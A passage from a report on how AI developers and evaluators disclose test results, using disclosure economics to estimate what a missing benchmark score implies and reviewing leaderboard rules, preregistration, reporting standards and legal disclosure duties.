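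METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Each omission may have been good editing, but if an evaluator holds unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, its report will be too favourable overall, even if every sentence is true. METR stands by its conclusions despite these pressures.

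There is some evidence that METR can publish findings a company might dislike. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's feedback did not change any of the reviewers' conclusions, although Anthropic could have blocked the whole review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These examples show that evaluators given access don't always agree with the developer, but we can't tell from them how many criticisms evaluators never wrote down.

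Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions. According to EconoTimes, it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. A company that can only redact can't suppress a whole report, but it may be able to remove the evidence readers need to check it.

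Money can create a second kind of dependence. METR did its pre-release tests for Anthropic under an unpaid agreement, so if it had lost Anthropic's goodwill, it would have lost access but not a fee. Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, could lose both. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

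A publicly funded evaluator doesn't need fees from developers, but it still depends on them for access to unreleased models. The British institute is funded by the government, yet it had no way to obtain Mythos 5.1 before release when Anthropic didn't offer it. This dependence gives evaluators a reason to avoid upsetting developers.

### How companies respond to findings

Outside tests can improve a model only if the developer acts on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard, looked for public evidence that developers do. The study collected 449 reports on advanced AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

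The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. For 154 (86%) of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the developer had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the developer explicitly linked it to the finding.

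Under that strict definition, a company that quietly fixed a fault after reading an evaluator's report would count as not having responded, as would one that announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator. The 86% therefore measures how often the public cannot trace a fix to an outside finding, and the share of findings that companies ignored is probably lower. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

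Governments also left little public record. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) had some documented influence on policy, but only one led to binding action.

The study could track only findings that evaluators had published and tied to a known model or developer. It could not follow up a weakness in an unnamed model like DERWENT, a result in an unpublished US government review, or a criticism that an evaluator dropped to protect its access. Companies might respond more often to problems they learn about privately, since they can fix them before release, or less often, since nobody outside would know about the problems.

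## What a missing score tells the reader

Someone choosing between models often finds that one of them has no score on a benchmark they care about. Ignoring the gap favors developers that hide bad results, and worst-case bounds on the missing score usually don't settle which model ranks higher. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out, and that sellers who expect this will disclose nearly everything. AI developers clearly withhold more than that, so some of those conditions must not hold for them.

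### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors could mislead buyers by keeping quiet. In his example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can leave the box unlabelled, but can't lie on a label. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, a buyer who sees "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six.

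Benchmark scores could work the same way. Suppose models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each developer knows its own. If nobody publishes, readers assume a score of 50, so every developer with a higher score gains by publishing. The unpublished scores now average 25, which gives developers above 25 a reason to publish, and the average falls to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing.

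Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. For AI benchmarks, the argument needs six conditions:

- The developer knows its score.
- Publishing the score costs nothing.
- Readers can check a published score, so lying doesn't pay.
- Readers know that the developer has a score and notice that it is missing.
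- Readers draw the sceptical conclusion.
- Everyone agrees that a higher score is better.

The conditions don't include competition or reputation. Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the buyer again, to give the seller the strongest possible reason to stay silent. He asked whether laws that force sellers to disclose add anything to laws against lying, and found that under his conditions they don't.

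### How the conditions fail for AI models

A score may be missing because the developer never ran the test. This is common for small developers and obscure benchmarks, but less plausible for a large company and a popular benchmark. Anthropic, for example, had scores on 212 benchmarks to share with METR.

Publishing a score costs a developer almost nothing, but obtaining it can cost thousands of dollars, and publishing the details can help attackers. Developers might also worry about helping competitors. In the Stanford lecture slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith distinguishes news about a firm's own progress, which tends to discourage rivals, from news about demand, which tends to attract them. Benchmark scores are mostly news about the developer's own progress, so fear of helping competitors is a weak reason to omit a good score.

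Readers can check scores on public benchmarks if the model is on sale, but not scores on tests that a developer built for its own use. Disputes over settings also weaken published scores, because readers who suspect that a developer chose a flattering setup will discount its result. A developer with an honest but unremarkable score then gains less by publishing it. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can verify this because "best" has no agreed meaning, and the same is true of claims to have the most intelligent model.

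When a seller's claims are too hard to verify, Grossman proposes a warranty on something easier to observe. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for winning a case and $1,000 for losing it doesn't have to explain his record. Similarly, the seller of a coding agent could charge only for tasks that it completes. A buyer with such a contract would need the missing benchmark score less, though the two sides would have to agree on what counts as complete.

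A missing score is hard to notice when developers used 231 benchmarks in a single year and had so few in common. Milgrom's proof assumes that buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," which no reader of a model announcement can do.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's results. The seller then reports its best ones, and the buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one reported. A launch announcement with room for ten benchmarks is close to this case. Suppose a developer ran 30, and the differences between its scores and what readers would have predicted are independent and follow a bell curve. The best ten should average about 1.1 standard deviations above prediction, so a reader could subtract that much. But the reader would need to know that the developer ran 30, because the announcement would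 look the same if it had run only those ten, and then no correction would be needed.

Finally, a higher score isn't always better for the developer. A high score on a bioweapons test may alarm regulators, while a low one may suggest a weak model. Smith describes a 1990 model of disclosure by Wagenhofer in which an outsider can harm the firm and is more likely to do so after good news. In some of its solutions, the firm discloses only moderate results. If developers behave this way, a missing score on a dangerous-capability test could be unusually high or unusually low, so a reader can't assume that it is low.

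### A model of partial silence

The possibility that a developer never ran the test is enough to stop the unravelling. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price without changing future earnings. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, and a manager without news can't prove it. Managers with bad news can therefore pass as managers with no news.

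Suppose models' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a benchmark measures it exactly. Each developer has a result with probability q, regardless of its model's quality. Developers want readers to think as highly of their models as possible. Each one publishes its result if it is above some threshold T and otherwise stays silent.

A developer whose result is exactly T must do equally well either way. If it publishes, readers estimate its quality at T. If it stays silent, they estimate it at the average quality of all silent developers. The threshold is therefore the number that makes these equal:

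T = [(1 − q) × 0.5 + q × T × T/2] / [(1 − q) + q × T]

The denominator is the share of developers that stay silent, which is the 1 − q with no result plus the q × T with a result below T. The numerator is the sum of each group's share times its average quality, which is 0.5 for developers with no result and T/2 for those hiding one.

If q is 0.8, the equation becomes T = (0.1 + 0.4T²) / (0.2 + 0.8T), which simplifies to 0.4T² + 0.2T − 0.1 = 0. The positive solution is T = 0.309. About 45% of developers report no score, either because they have no result (20%) or because they are hiding one (25%). The best estimate of the quality of a model with no reported score is 0.31, compared with 0.5 if readers knew that its developer had never run the test.

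For any q, the share of silent developers is √(1 − q), and the threshold is that share divided by one plus itself.

| Chance that a developer has a result | Estimated quality of a silent model | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 | 89% | 11% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

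A missing score becomes stronger evidence of a poor result as testing becomes more common, for two reasons. Fewer developers are silent because they have no result to report, which lowers the average quality of the silent group. Developers just below the old threshold for publishing then gain by publishing, which removes the best hidden results from the group and lowers the average again. But even a few developers without results allow many more to hide theirs. If 99% of developers have a result, 10% of all developers still stay silent, and nine in ten of those are hiding a result.

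The estimate of 0.31 averages over two very different groups, models whose developers have no result and models whose developers have one but didn't report it. A model with no reported score has a 45% chance of being in the first group, and it could then be excellent. Overall, its chance of being better than the average model is about 22%.

The threshold also explains why a developer may publish a score below a competitor's. GPT-6 Astra scored 7.8 points below Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, but publishing the score could still help OpenAI if readers would otherwise have assumed a lower one. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict, perhaps because they want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits. A missing score is therefore less suspicious if the developer regularly publishes poor results.

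### From the model to benchmark points

Readers usually know something about a model from its other scores, so a prediction with a bell curve of possible errors around it is a more realistic starting point than an even spread between 0 and 1. Smith proves that the chance of disclosure then doesn't depend on the curve's centre or width. A wider curve moves the disclosure threshold down in exact proportion, so a missing score should lower the reader's estimate by a fixed number of standard deviations.

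The last column below uses a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the rough figure derived earlier from BenchPress's prediction errors.

| Chance that the developer has a result | Reduction in standard deviations | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 1.16 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 1.72 | 11.7 |

These reductions can serve as the delta in a tipping-point calculation. In the earlier five-benchmark example, model A led with predictions in place of its two missing scores, but would fall behind if those predictions were more than 3.3 points too high on average. A reader should therefore favour B if there is more than about a 70% chance that A's developer had the results, and A otherwise.

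How much a missing score tells the reader depends on the chance that the developer had a result and would have published it if it were good. Nobody has measured this chance for AI developers, so readers have to guess it. A company that drops a benchmark because it is saturated, whatever its own score, counts as having no result for this purpose.

### Whether people are sceptical enough

Dye's model still assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this assumption with a simple game in which a sender with private information chooses whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acts. They also asked players about their beliefs to find out whether senders who hid information expected receivers to draw the wrong conclusion.

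Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, so senders were right to expect to benefit from withholding it.

Readers of model announcements probably do worse than these receivers. They first have to notice that a score is missing, and they seldom get feedback, because most missing scores never appear. Professional buyers who run their own tests may be an exception.

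Suppose half of all readers ignore a missing score and assume the AI model is of average quality, while the other half reason correctly. With q at 0.8, the threshold rises from 0.31 to 0.41, and the share of developers who don't report a score rises from 45% to 53%. Models without a reported score have an average quality of about 0.32, so the first group of readers overestimates it by 0.18.

Trusting readers can be enough to stop the unravelling. If every developer has a result and publishing is free, but half of readers ignore missing scores, developers with results below one third still stay silent. More testing may therefore not be enough to bring bad results into the open.

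### A benchmark that disappears

When a large developer drops a benchmark that it reported for its previous model, it is unlikely to have done so because it didn't know about the benchmark or couldn't afford to run it. Unless the benchmark is saturated or discredited, a reader might reasonably put the chance that the developer had a publishable result at 80% to 95%. That would justify lowering the predicted score by about 4 to 8 points. If the leading models all score close to the maximum, a reduction of less than a point is enough.

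OpenAI's omission of SWE-Bench Pro from its GPT-6 Astra tables calls for a larger reduction in the estimated score, because Astra's score is harder to predict. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6% on that benchmark, and Astra beat Sol by an average of 9.1 points on the six coding results that OpenAI published, which suggests a score of about 74% for Astra. But the six gains have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so an 80% chance of a hidden result lowers the estimate by about 6 points, to 68%. A 95% chance lowers it to about 63%.

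Six uneven gains are a poor basis for a bell curve. The lower figure would also mean that Astra was slightly worse than its predecessor, which is hard to believe. An estimate in the high 60s seems reasonable. That estimate strengthens the earlier suspicion that Astra trailed Fable 5, but it doesn't imply that Astra did disastrously.

A developer's later behaviour can also help readers tell whether it withheld a score. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to investors who learn bad news from another source. If managers then publish information that is better than investors feared, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding it. Suppose readers expect a model with no published score to reach 68%, and an outside tester then reports 55%. A developer that has withheld its own result of 62% now has a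 reason to publish it. The inference is less certain for AI models, because the developer might have run the test in response to the outsider's report, but the date of the run would show whether it did.

### A small laboratory and an expensive test

A laboratory that can't afford a test has no result to hide. If a reader thinks there is only a 20% chance that a laboratory ran the test, the missing score should lower the reader's estimate of the result by about half a point, which is too little to matter. Even at 50%, the reduction is only about 2 points.

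But "can't afford" may mean "didn't expect the result to be worth the money". Smith's slides include a model for this situation, in which the firm knows its quality but must pay a cost c to disclose it. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, the firm stays silent below a threshold T that satisfies:

T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

Here c is the cost as a fraction of what the firm would gain if readers moved from the lowest possible estimate to the highest. Suppose a test costs $3,000 and that gain is worth $10,000 to a small laboratory. Then c is 0.3, the laboratory stays silent if its quality is below 0.6, and readers should estimate the quality of a model with no score at 0.3. If the gain were worth $6,000 or less, no laboratory would pay for the test, and readers should leave their estimate at 0.5. For a company that stood to gain $30 million, c would be 0.0001, and cost could explain almost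 no missing scores.

A missing score is therefore least informative when the test costs about as much as a good result would bring in. Under the model, a reader in the $10,000 example should lower the estimate as much as for a large developer that probably had a result. That is too harsh for most small laboratories, because this assumes they know how good their AI systems are before paying for the test. In practice, they have only a rough idea from cheaper tests.

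A laboratory's other published results can show whether cost explains a missing score. If it reports only cheap benchmarks, readers need to lower their estimate of the missing score by no more than a point or two. If it paid for several equally expensive tests but left out one that its rivals report, readers should treat the omission more like one by a large company. They should remain quite uncertain about the score in either case, since an innocent reason for leaving it out doesn't make it any better.

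### A model held back at a government's request

When a government asks a developer to keep a model from a foreign evaluator, the missing score may not be the developer's choice. How much it should change a reader's view of the model depends on whether the request was related to problems with the model.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious problem that the evaluator would have found. If the government holds back every new model from testing, a missing score is equally likely with or without a problem, so the chance stays at 10%. If the developer decides instead, and would withhold 60% of models with a problem but only 10% of those without one, a missing score raises the chance to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%.

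If there was an 80% chance that a blanket request would determine whether the test was run, and a 20% chance that the developer would decide freely, the missing test raises the chance of a problem only from 10% to 11%. If the two were equally likely, the chance rises to 14%. These figures are invented, but they show that a plausible outside cause removes most of the reason for suspicion, even if the reader isn't sure it was the actual cause.

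Claude Mythos 5.1 is roughly in this position. The missing British test would be uninformative if the blanket US policy that Stan describes was behind Anthropic's decision, but it isn't certain that it was. A reader should therefore become slightly more suspicious at most. Without the British test, a reader is still less certain about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

A missing score would mean more after the US reversal that The Straits Times reported in October than it did before. A developer that declines to take part can no longer cite the earlier US position as an excuse, so unless it gives another good reason, readers should treat the decision as the developer's own.

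## Rules that limit selective participation

Developers rarely have to explain why a score is missing, so readers have to guess. Leaderboard organisers, benchmark authors and governments could reduce the guesswork by requiring developers to publish certain results or by taking some choices away from them. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, which variants to submit, which models to release and which outside evaluators to admit, and most of the available rules constrain only one or two of these choices.

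### Publishing every submitted score

Singh and colleagues made five proposals for Chatbot Arena. The most far-reaching would have Arena permanently publish the score of every variant a developer submits. Arena's current rules still let developers keep the scores of unreleased variants private.

The proposal to publish every tested variant's score would constrain the choice of variants. A developer could still test 27 and release the best, but readers would see the other 26 scores and could estimate how much luck had raised the winner's. The organiser already has the scores, so publishing them would take it almost no extra work.

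The rule would have to cover tests that a developer stops early. Arena could publish the rating and vote count a variant had when its developer withdrew it.

A developer could also select a variant without Arena knowing. For example, it could use the conversations that Arena shares to train a program that predicts voters' choices, compare 27 variants with that program, and submit only the winner. Luck would then have little effect on the published score, because the developer wouldn't have chosen the variant by its Arena votes. But the model would still be tailored to Arena's voters.

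One objection to compulsory publication is that it would deter developers from testing early. They may not want rivals to learn about an unreleased model, or journalists to write about a weak prototype. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has valid uses, since it lets Arena's visitors try models in development while keeping the models anonymous before release. In the earlier example with 27 variants, the developer used Arena to find a model about 48 points better than one chosen at random. Users might lose that improvement if the rule drove the developer away from Arena.

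They would probably lose less, because the developer could pay its own testers to compare the variants. Arena could also address most of the objection by waiting until the developer releases a model from the batch, then listing the others by number rather than name, with their ratings and vote counts. If the developer shelved the whole batch, Arena could publish the list after six months. Rivals would learn little from it, and readers could still correct the winning score for luck.

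Some developers might decline to participate even on these terms. Arena could still test their models after release without asking, so it would lose early previews but could still list the models. A bigger risk is that developers would move their private tests to a leaderboard with looser rules, so the rule would work better if several leaderboards adopted it together.

### Capping private variants

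Singh and colleagues also proposed a strict public limit on private testing, such as three variants per developer at a time. This would reduce the advantage of testing many variants but not eliminate it. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the best of three variants should score about 22 points above average, compared with 52 for the best of 27. If the variants are identical, the gain from luck falls from about 13 points to 5.

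This limit applies only to simultaneous tests, so a developer could test 27 variants in nine rounds of three and gain as much as before. A limit on the total number of variants tested before each release would prevent that, though the organiser would need to count entries from subsidiaries and partners as the developer's own.

A cap would also force developers with many promising ideas to drop some of them untested. If Arena published every score, careful readers could correct for the number of variants and would have less need for a cap. But most people look only at the ranking, and a cap would make that fairer without any effort from them. A cap would also stop one developer from collecting a large share of visitors' conversations. Singh and colleagues recommend combining the two rules.

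Their other three proposals constrain Arena rather than the developers. Arena would remove the same proportion of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, for example the lowest-scoring 30% of each group. It would pair the models for which more votes would most reduce uncertainty, and it would list every model it removed.

### Rescoring on fresh data

Arena needs only new votes to retest a chosen variant and remove the luck from its score, but a fixed benchmark needs new questions written by experts. The organiser must then run older models on them too, because the new set may be easier or harder.

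Rescoring limits what a developer gains from choosing among variants, but it doesn't affect which benchmarks the developer reports. It also works only if the developer makes its final choice before it sees the fresh score. Otherwise, it could keep replacing its model until it liked the fresh score, and would then be selecting the best of several. The organiser could prevent this by keeping the scores of all released versions on the leaderboard, including replaced ones.

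### One set of tests for every public model

The most direct way to stop developers from choosing their benchmarks is for an organiser to run the same tests on every public model. Artificial Analysis does this with its indices, which showed on release day that GPT-6.2 Astra had not progressed on coding.

The main drawback is the expense. If a full set of tests cost $3,000 per release, testing all 139 releases in Baack and colleagues' count for 2025 would cost about $420,000. That is a small sum for the developers together but a large one for a university group. Developers could pay a flat fee into a common fund, so that an organiser's income didn't depend on giving any of them a good score.

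To get around the tests, a developer could train its model specifically for them, so the organiser should keep some questions secret. The developer could also recognise the organiser's account and provide a better version of the model than customers get, so the organiser should repeat some tests through an ordinary account under another name. Finally, the developer could restrict sales of its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. An organiser that tests only public models cannot prevent this.

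The organiser's own choices then matter more. If half of its tests involve coding, the ranking will favour developers whose models are good at coding. The organiser should therefore decide how it will add and retire tests before it sees how the next models perform on them.

### Registering tests in advance

A developer that runs its own tests could instead declare them before it knows the results. Medical researchers do this by registering a clinical trial in a public database and naming a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Readers can later check whether they reported it. An AI developer could similarly register the benchmarks it planned to report, the settings, and the number of variants it would test, which would constrain its choice of benchmarks and variants.

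The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). From 2000 onwards, every team registered its trial on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results, which no team had done before.

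| | Results published before 2000 | Results published from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Clear benefit on the primary outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Clear harm | 1 | 1 |
| Papers that specified a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Trials that compared the treatment with a placebo | 18 | 16 |

The share of trials that found a clear benefit fell from 57% to 8%, a drop too large to plausibly be chance. Registration could have contributed by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on any one outcome, so a team that measured 27 independent outcomes would have about an even chance of finding at least one to report.

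Kaplan and Irvin checked how many of the registered trials could have claimed success in this way. In 12 of the 25, the treatment significantly improved a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Including the two that succeeded on their primary outcome, up to 14 trials (56%) could have reported a positive result, almost the same share as before 2000.

### Limits of the heart-trial evidence

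Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Their sample is small, and other things changed at about the same time. Ordinary treatment for heart disease improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add anything. NHLBI also became directly involved in designing and running nearly 80% of the later trials. Tougher comparisons are a less likely explanation, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

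Eighteen of the 25 registered trials in their paper began before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so those researchers could not have registered there at the start. Registration may have stopped them from changing their main outcome late in the trial, but it can't have influenced their original choice. The sample also contains no trials published from 1997 to 1999, so it can't show whether positive results fell suddenly when registration began or had already been declining.

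The later trials also tended to use more demanding outcomes, but this explains little of the fall. About 16 of the earlier trials judged the treatment by measures such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. Among the trials that counted illness or deaths, the share with a clear benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

The 12 registered trials with other positive results are better evidence than the before-and-after comparison, because they don't depend on the two periods being alike in other ways. They show that researchers often had a flattering alternative to report, but not how many of the earlier researchers reported one.

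### When researchers depart from the registered plan

Registration lets others detect a change of plan, but only if they compare the report with the registration. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on how often the two differ. A 2023 analysis that combined 89 articles found that about a third of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome, and the estimate for secondary outcomes was between 50% and 75%.

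A discrepancy doesn't prove bias, because researchers can have good reasons to change a plan. But in one study that Prieto and colleagues cite, 19 of the 23 changes whose effect could be assessed favoured a statistically significant result. Researchers also seldom explain their changes. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found changes to the primary outcome in 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 of the reports justified them.

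Leading medical journals have not stopped selective reporting either. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* summarises a project that checked 67 trials in five top journals. The trial reports left out 354 outcomes specified in advance and added 357 others without saying so, more than five of each per trial.

Many researchers don't register their trials. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials with a registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. One government institute registered every heart trial it funded, so those trials are a favourable case.

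Vague registrations also leave researchers free to choose among results. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The treatment reduced the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition and by only 6% under another. Similarly, an AI developer that registered only the name of a coding benchmark could still choose the model variant, the software that helps the model edit code, the number of attempts, the time limit and whether to count refusals as failures.

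### Registration in AI evaluation

AI researchers have little experience with registration. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted in October 2025 that AI research venues did not require it. Journals and conferences also do not control launch announcements, where developers publish many of their scores.

A few researchers have begun to use preregistration. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) aims to reduce p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers first tested 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered their datasets, 11 configurations, rules for excluding answers, and a rule for choosing which future models to test. They then ran the registered tests on the six eligible models that came out later. Nobody could have seen the results before registration because the models weren't available yet.

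*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template that requires researchers to disclose what they did before registering: how many prompt versions they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. They must also decide in advance how to handle refusals and malformed answers. A similar form for developers would show how many model variants they tried before choosing one.

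Peeking at results before registering a test is a much bigger problem in AI than in medical research. A heart trial takes years and involves many hospitals, so a team can't easily run it in secret and then register it. An AI developer can run a benchmark in a few days, look at the score, and register the test the following week.

Developers could largely avoid this problem by registering their benchmarks when they release the previous model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, it could have listed the benchmarks it would report for its next major model. It would then have had to explain why it left SWE-Bench Pro out of the GPT-6 Astra tables. It could still have dropped saturated benchmarks under a rule set in advance, and added new ones if it labelled them as additions. A developer could still list tests that suit its general strengths, but it couldn't choose them based on the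 new model's scores.

Registering would cost a developer very little money, but it might reveal the developer's plans to rivals. To avoid this, the developer could give the registry a sealed list to open on launch day. The registry would have to open every list the developer had filed. Otherwise, the developer could file ten different lists and reveal only the one that made its model look best.

### What Evaluation Cards make visible

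Reporting standards specify what information should accompany a published score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that collects results from leaderboards, developers and researchers and puts them in one format. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations.

Each record shows who reported the score, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, whether the settings needed to repeat the test are available, and whether other reported scores differ. The system marks any gaps. Researchers see a list of the missing settings, while general readers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

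Of 50,461 results, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For an ordinary benchmark, the only required settings are the maximum length of the model's output and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Tests of AI agents also need details such as the limits on the agent's work, which were missing from every agent result.

Developers documented their tests less well than outsiders did. In the 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which the system had results from both, the developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' included an average of 16.6%. Some developers may have given their settings in footnotes or documents that the system didn't collect.

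Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, which was often not the developer. The developer was the only source for 0.8% of pairs on safety benchmarks and 15.1% on agent benchmarks. When only one party reports a score, readers have nothing to check it against. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold. Some differences will be due to chance or different settings.

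The 98.2% covers only model-benchmark pairs with at least one score. The models and benchmarks in the system could form about 3.7 million pairs, and about 98.7% of these have no score from anyone, though many of those tests would make no sense. The main limit of the approach is that Evaluation Cards can flag a missing setting on a published score but have no record to flag if a developer hides a score completely.

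The system imposes no penalty for gaps and gives no grades or rankings for completeness. Developers can therefore ignore its warnings without consequence unless customers, journalists or regulators ask about them. The system has a field for a link to a benchmark's registration, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks. This may only mean that the system's sources don't collect such links.

### What STREAM makes visible

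STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is more detailed but covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological dangers. Outsiders can also use its checklist to grade developers' reports, and a three-page template makes the standard easier to follow.

Several items on the checklist limit how freely a developer can reinterpret a bad result. The report should state the level of concern, what evidence would prove the developer's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. For example, a developer that has declared any score above 60% a cause for concern can't quietly raise the limit to 70% after its model scores 65%.

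The report should also describe how the testers tried to draw out the model's best performance, and how the results changed under other conditions.

STREAM grades how well tests are reported, not how good the tests are. A developer could get a good grade by fully describing an easy, uninformative test. It could also omit a test with alarming results and still score well, because most checklist items apply to tests already in the report. A reader would need a separate list of expected tests to notice the omission.

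### Legal duties in Europe, California and New York

Laws can require developers to publish information they would rather withhold. The main ones concern severe risks, though, and were not designed to help customers compare models.

| Rule | Who must test | What must be public | Must developers admit outsiders? | Are results comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Under the code, yes, with exceptions | No common set of tests |
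| California's SB 53 | Large developers, under their own frameworks | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments and results | No, but they must disclose outsiders' involvement | No common set of tests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, broadly as in California | Safety information, broadly as in California | No | No common set of tests |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | A roadmap for safety controls | Yes, an external auditor that the company hires | No common set of tests |

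The laws cover few models. Chae and colleagues note that the European and Californian disclosure duties apply mainly to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. The threshold is 10^25 operations in Europe and 10^26 in California. A smaller model can fall outside both laws even if it is popular, and a developer could sometimes stay below a threshold by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

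The EU's AI Act requires developers of models above its threshold to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories send a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but they publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

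The code requires more outside evaluation than the American state laws do. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed, or they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. A developer could evade the requirement by arguing that a new model is very similar to its last one, or by starting its search too late. It can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

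SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and to follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. For models the law covers, that rules out delays such as the six weeks between Grok 4's launch and its model card. These developers must also send California summaries of any risks they find from using unreleased models internally, but those summaries are not public.

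Because each developer writes its own framework, two companies can comply with SB 53 while running different tests. They can also redact trade secrets and information that might endanger the public, although they must describe and justify what they removed. Neither company has to publish ordinary benchmark results, such as a poor coding score.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. When the governor signed it that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that made it less demanding and closer to California's law, with a start date of 1 January 2027. The amended act also requires companies to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These reports could reveal a problem that a developer's tests missed, but not a test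 result that the developer chose to withhold.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 creates no legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and that President Trump called it morally binding. It sets out four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
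2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

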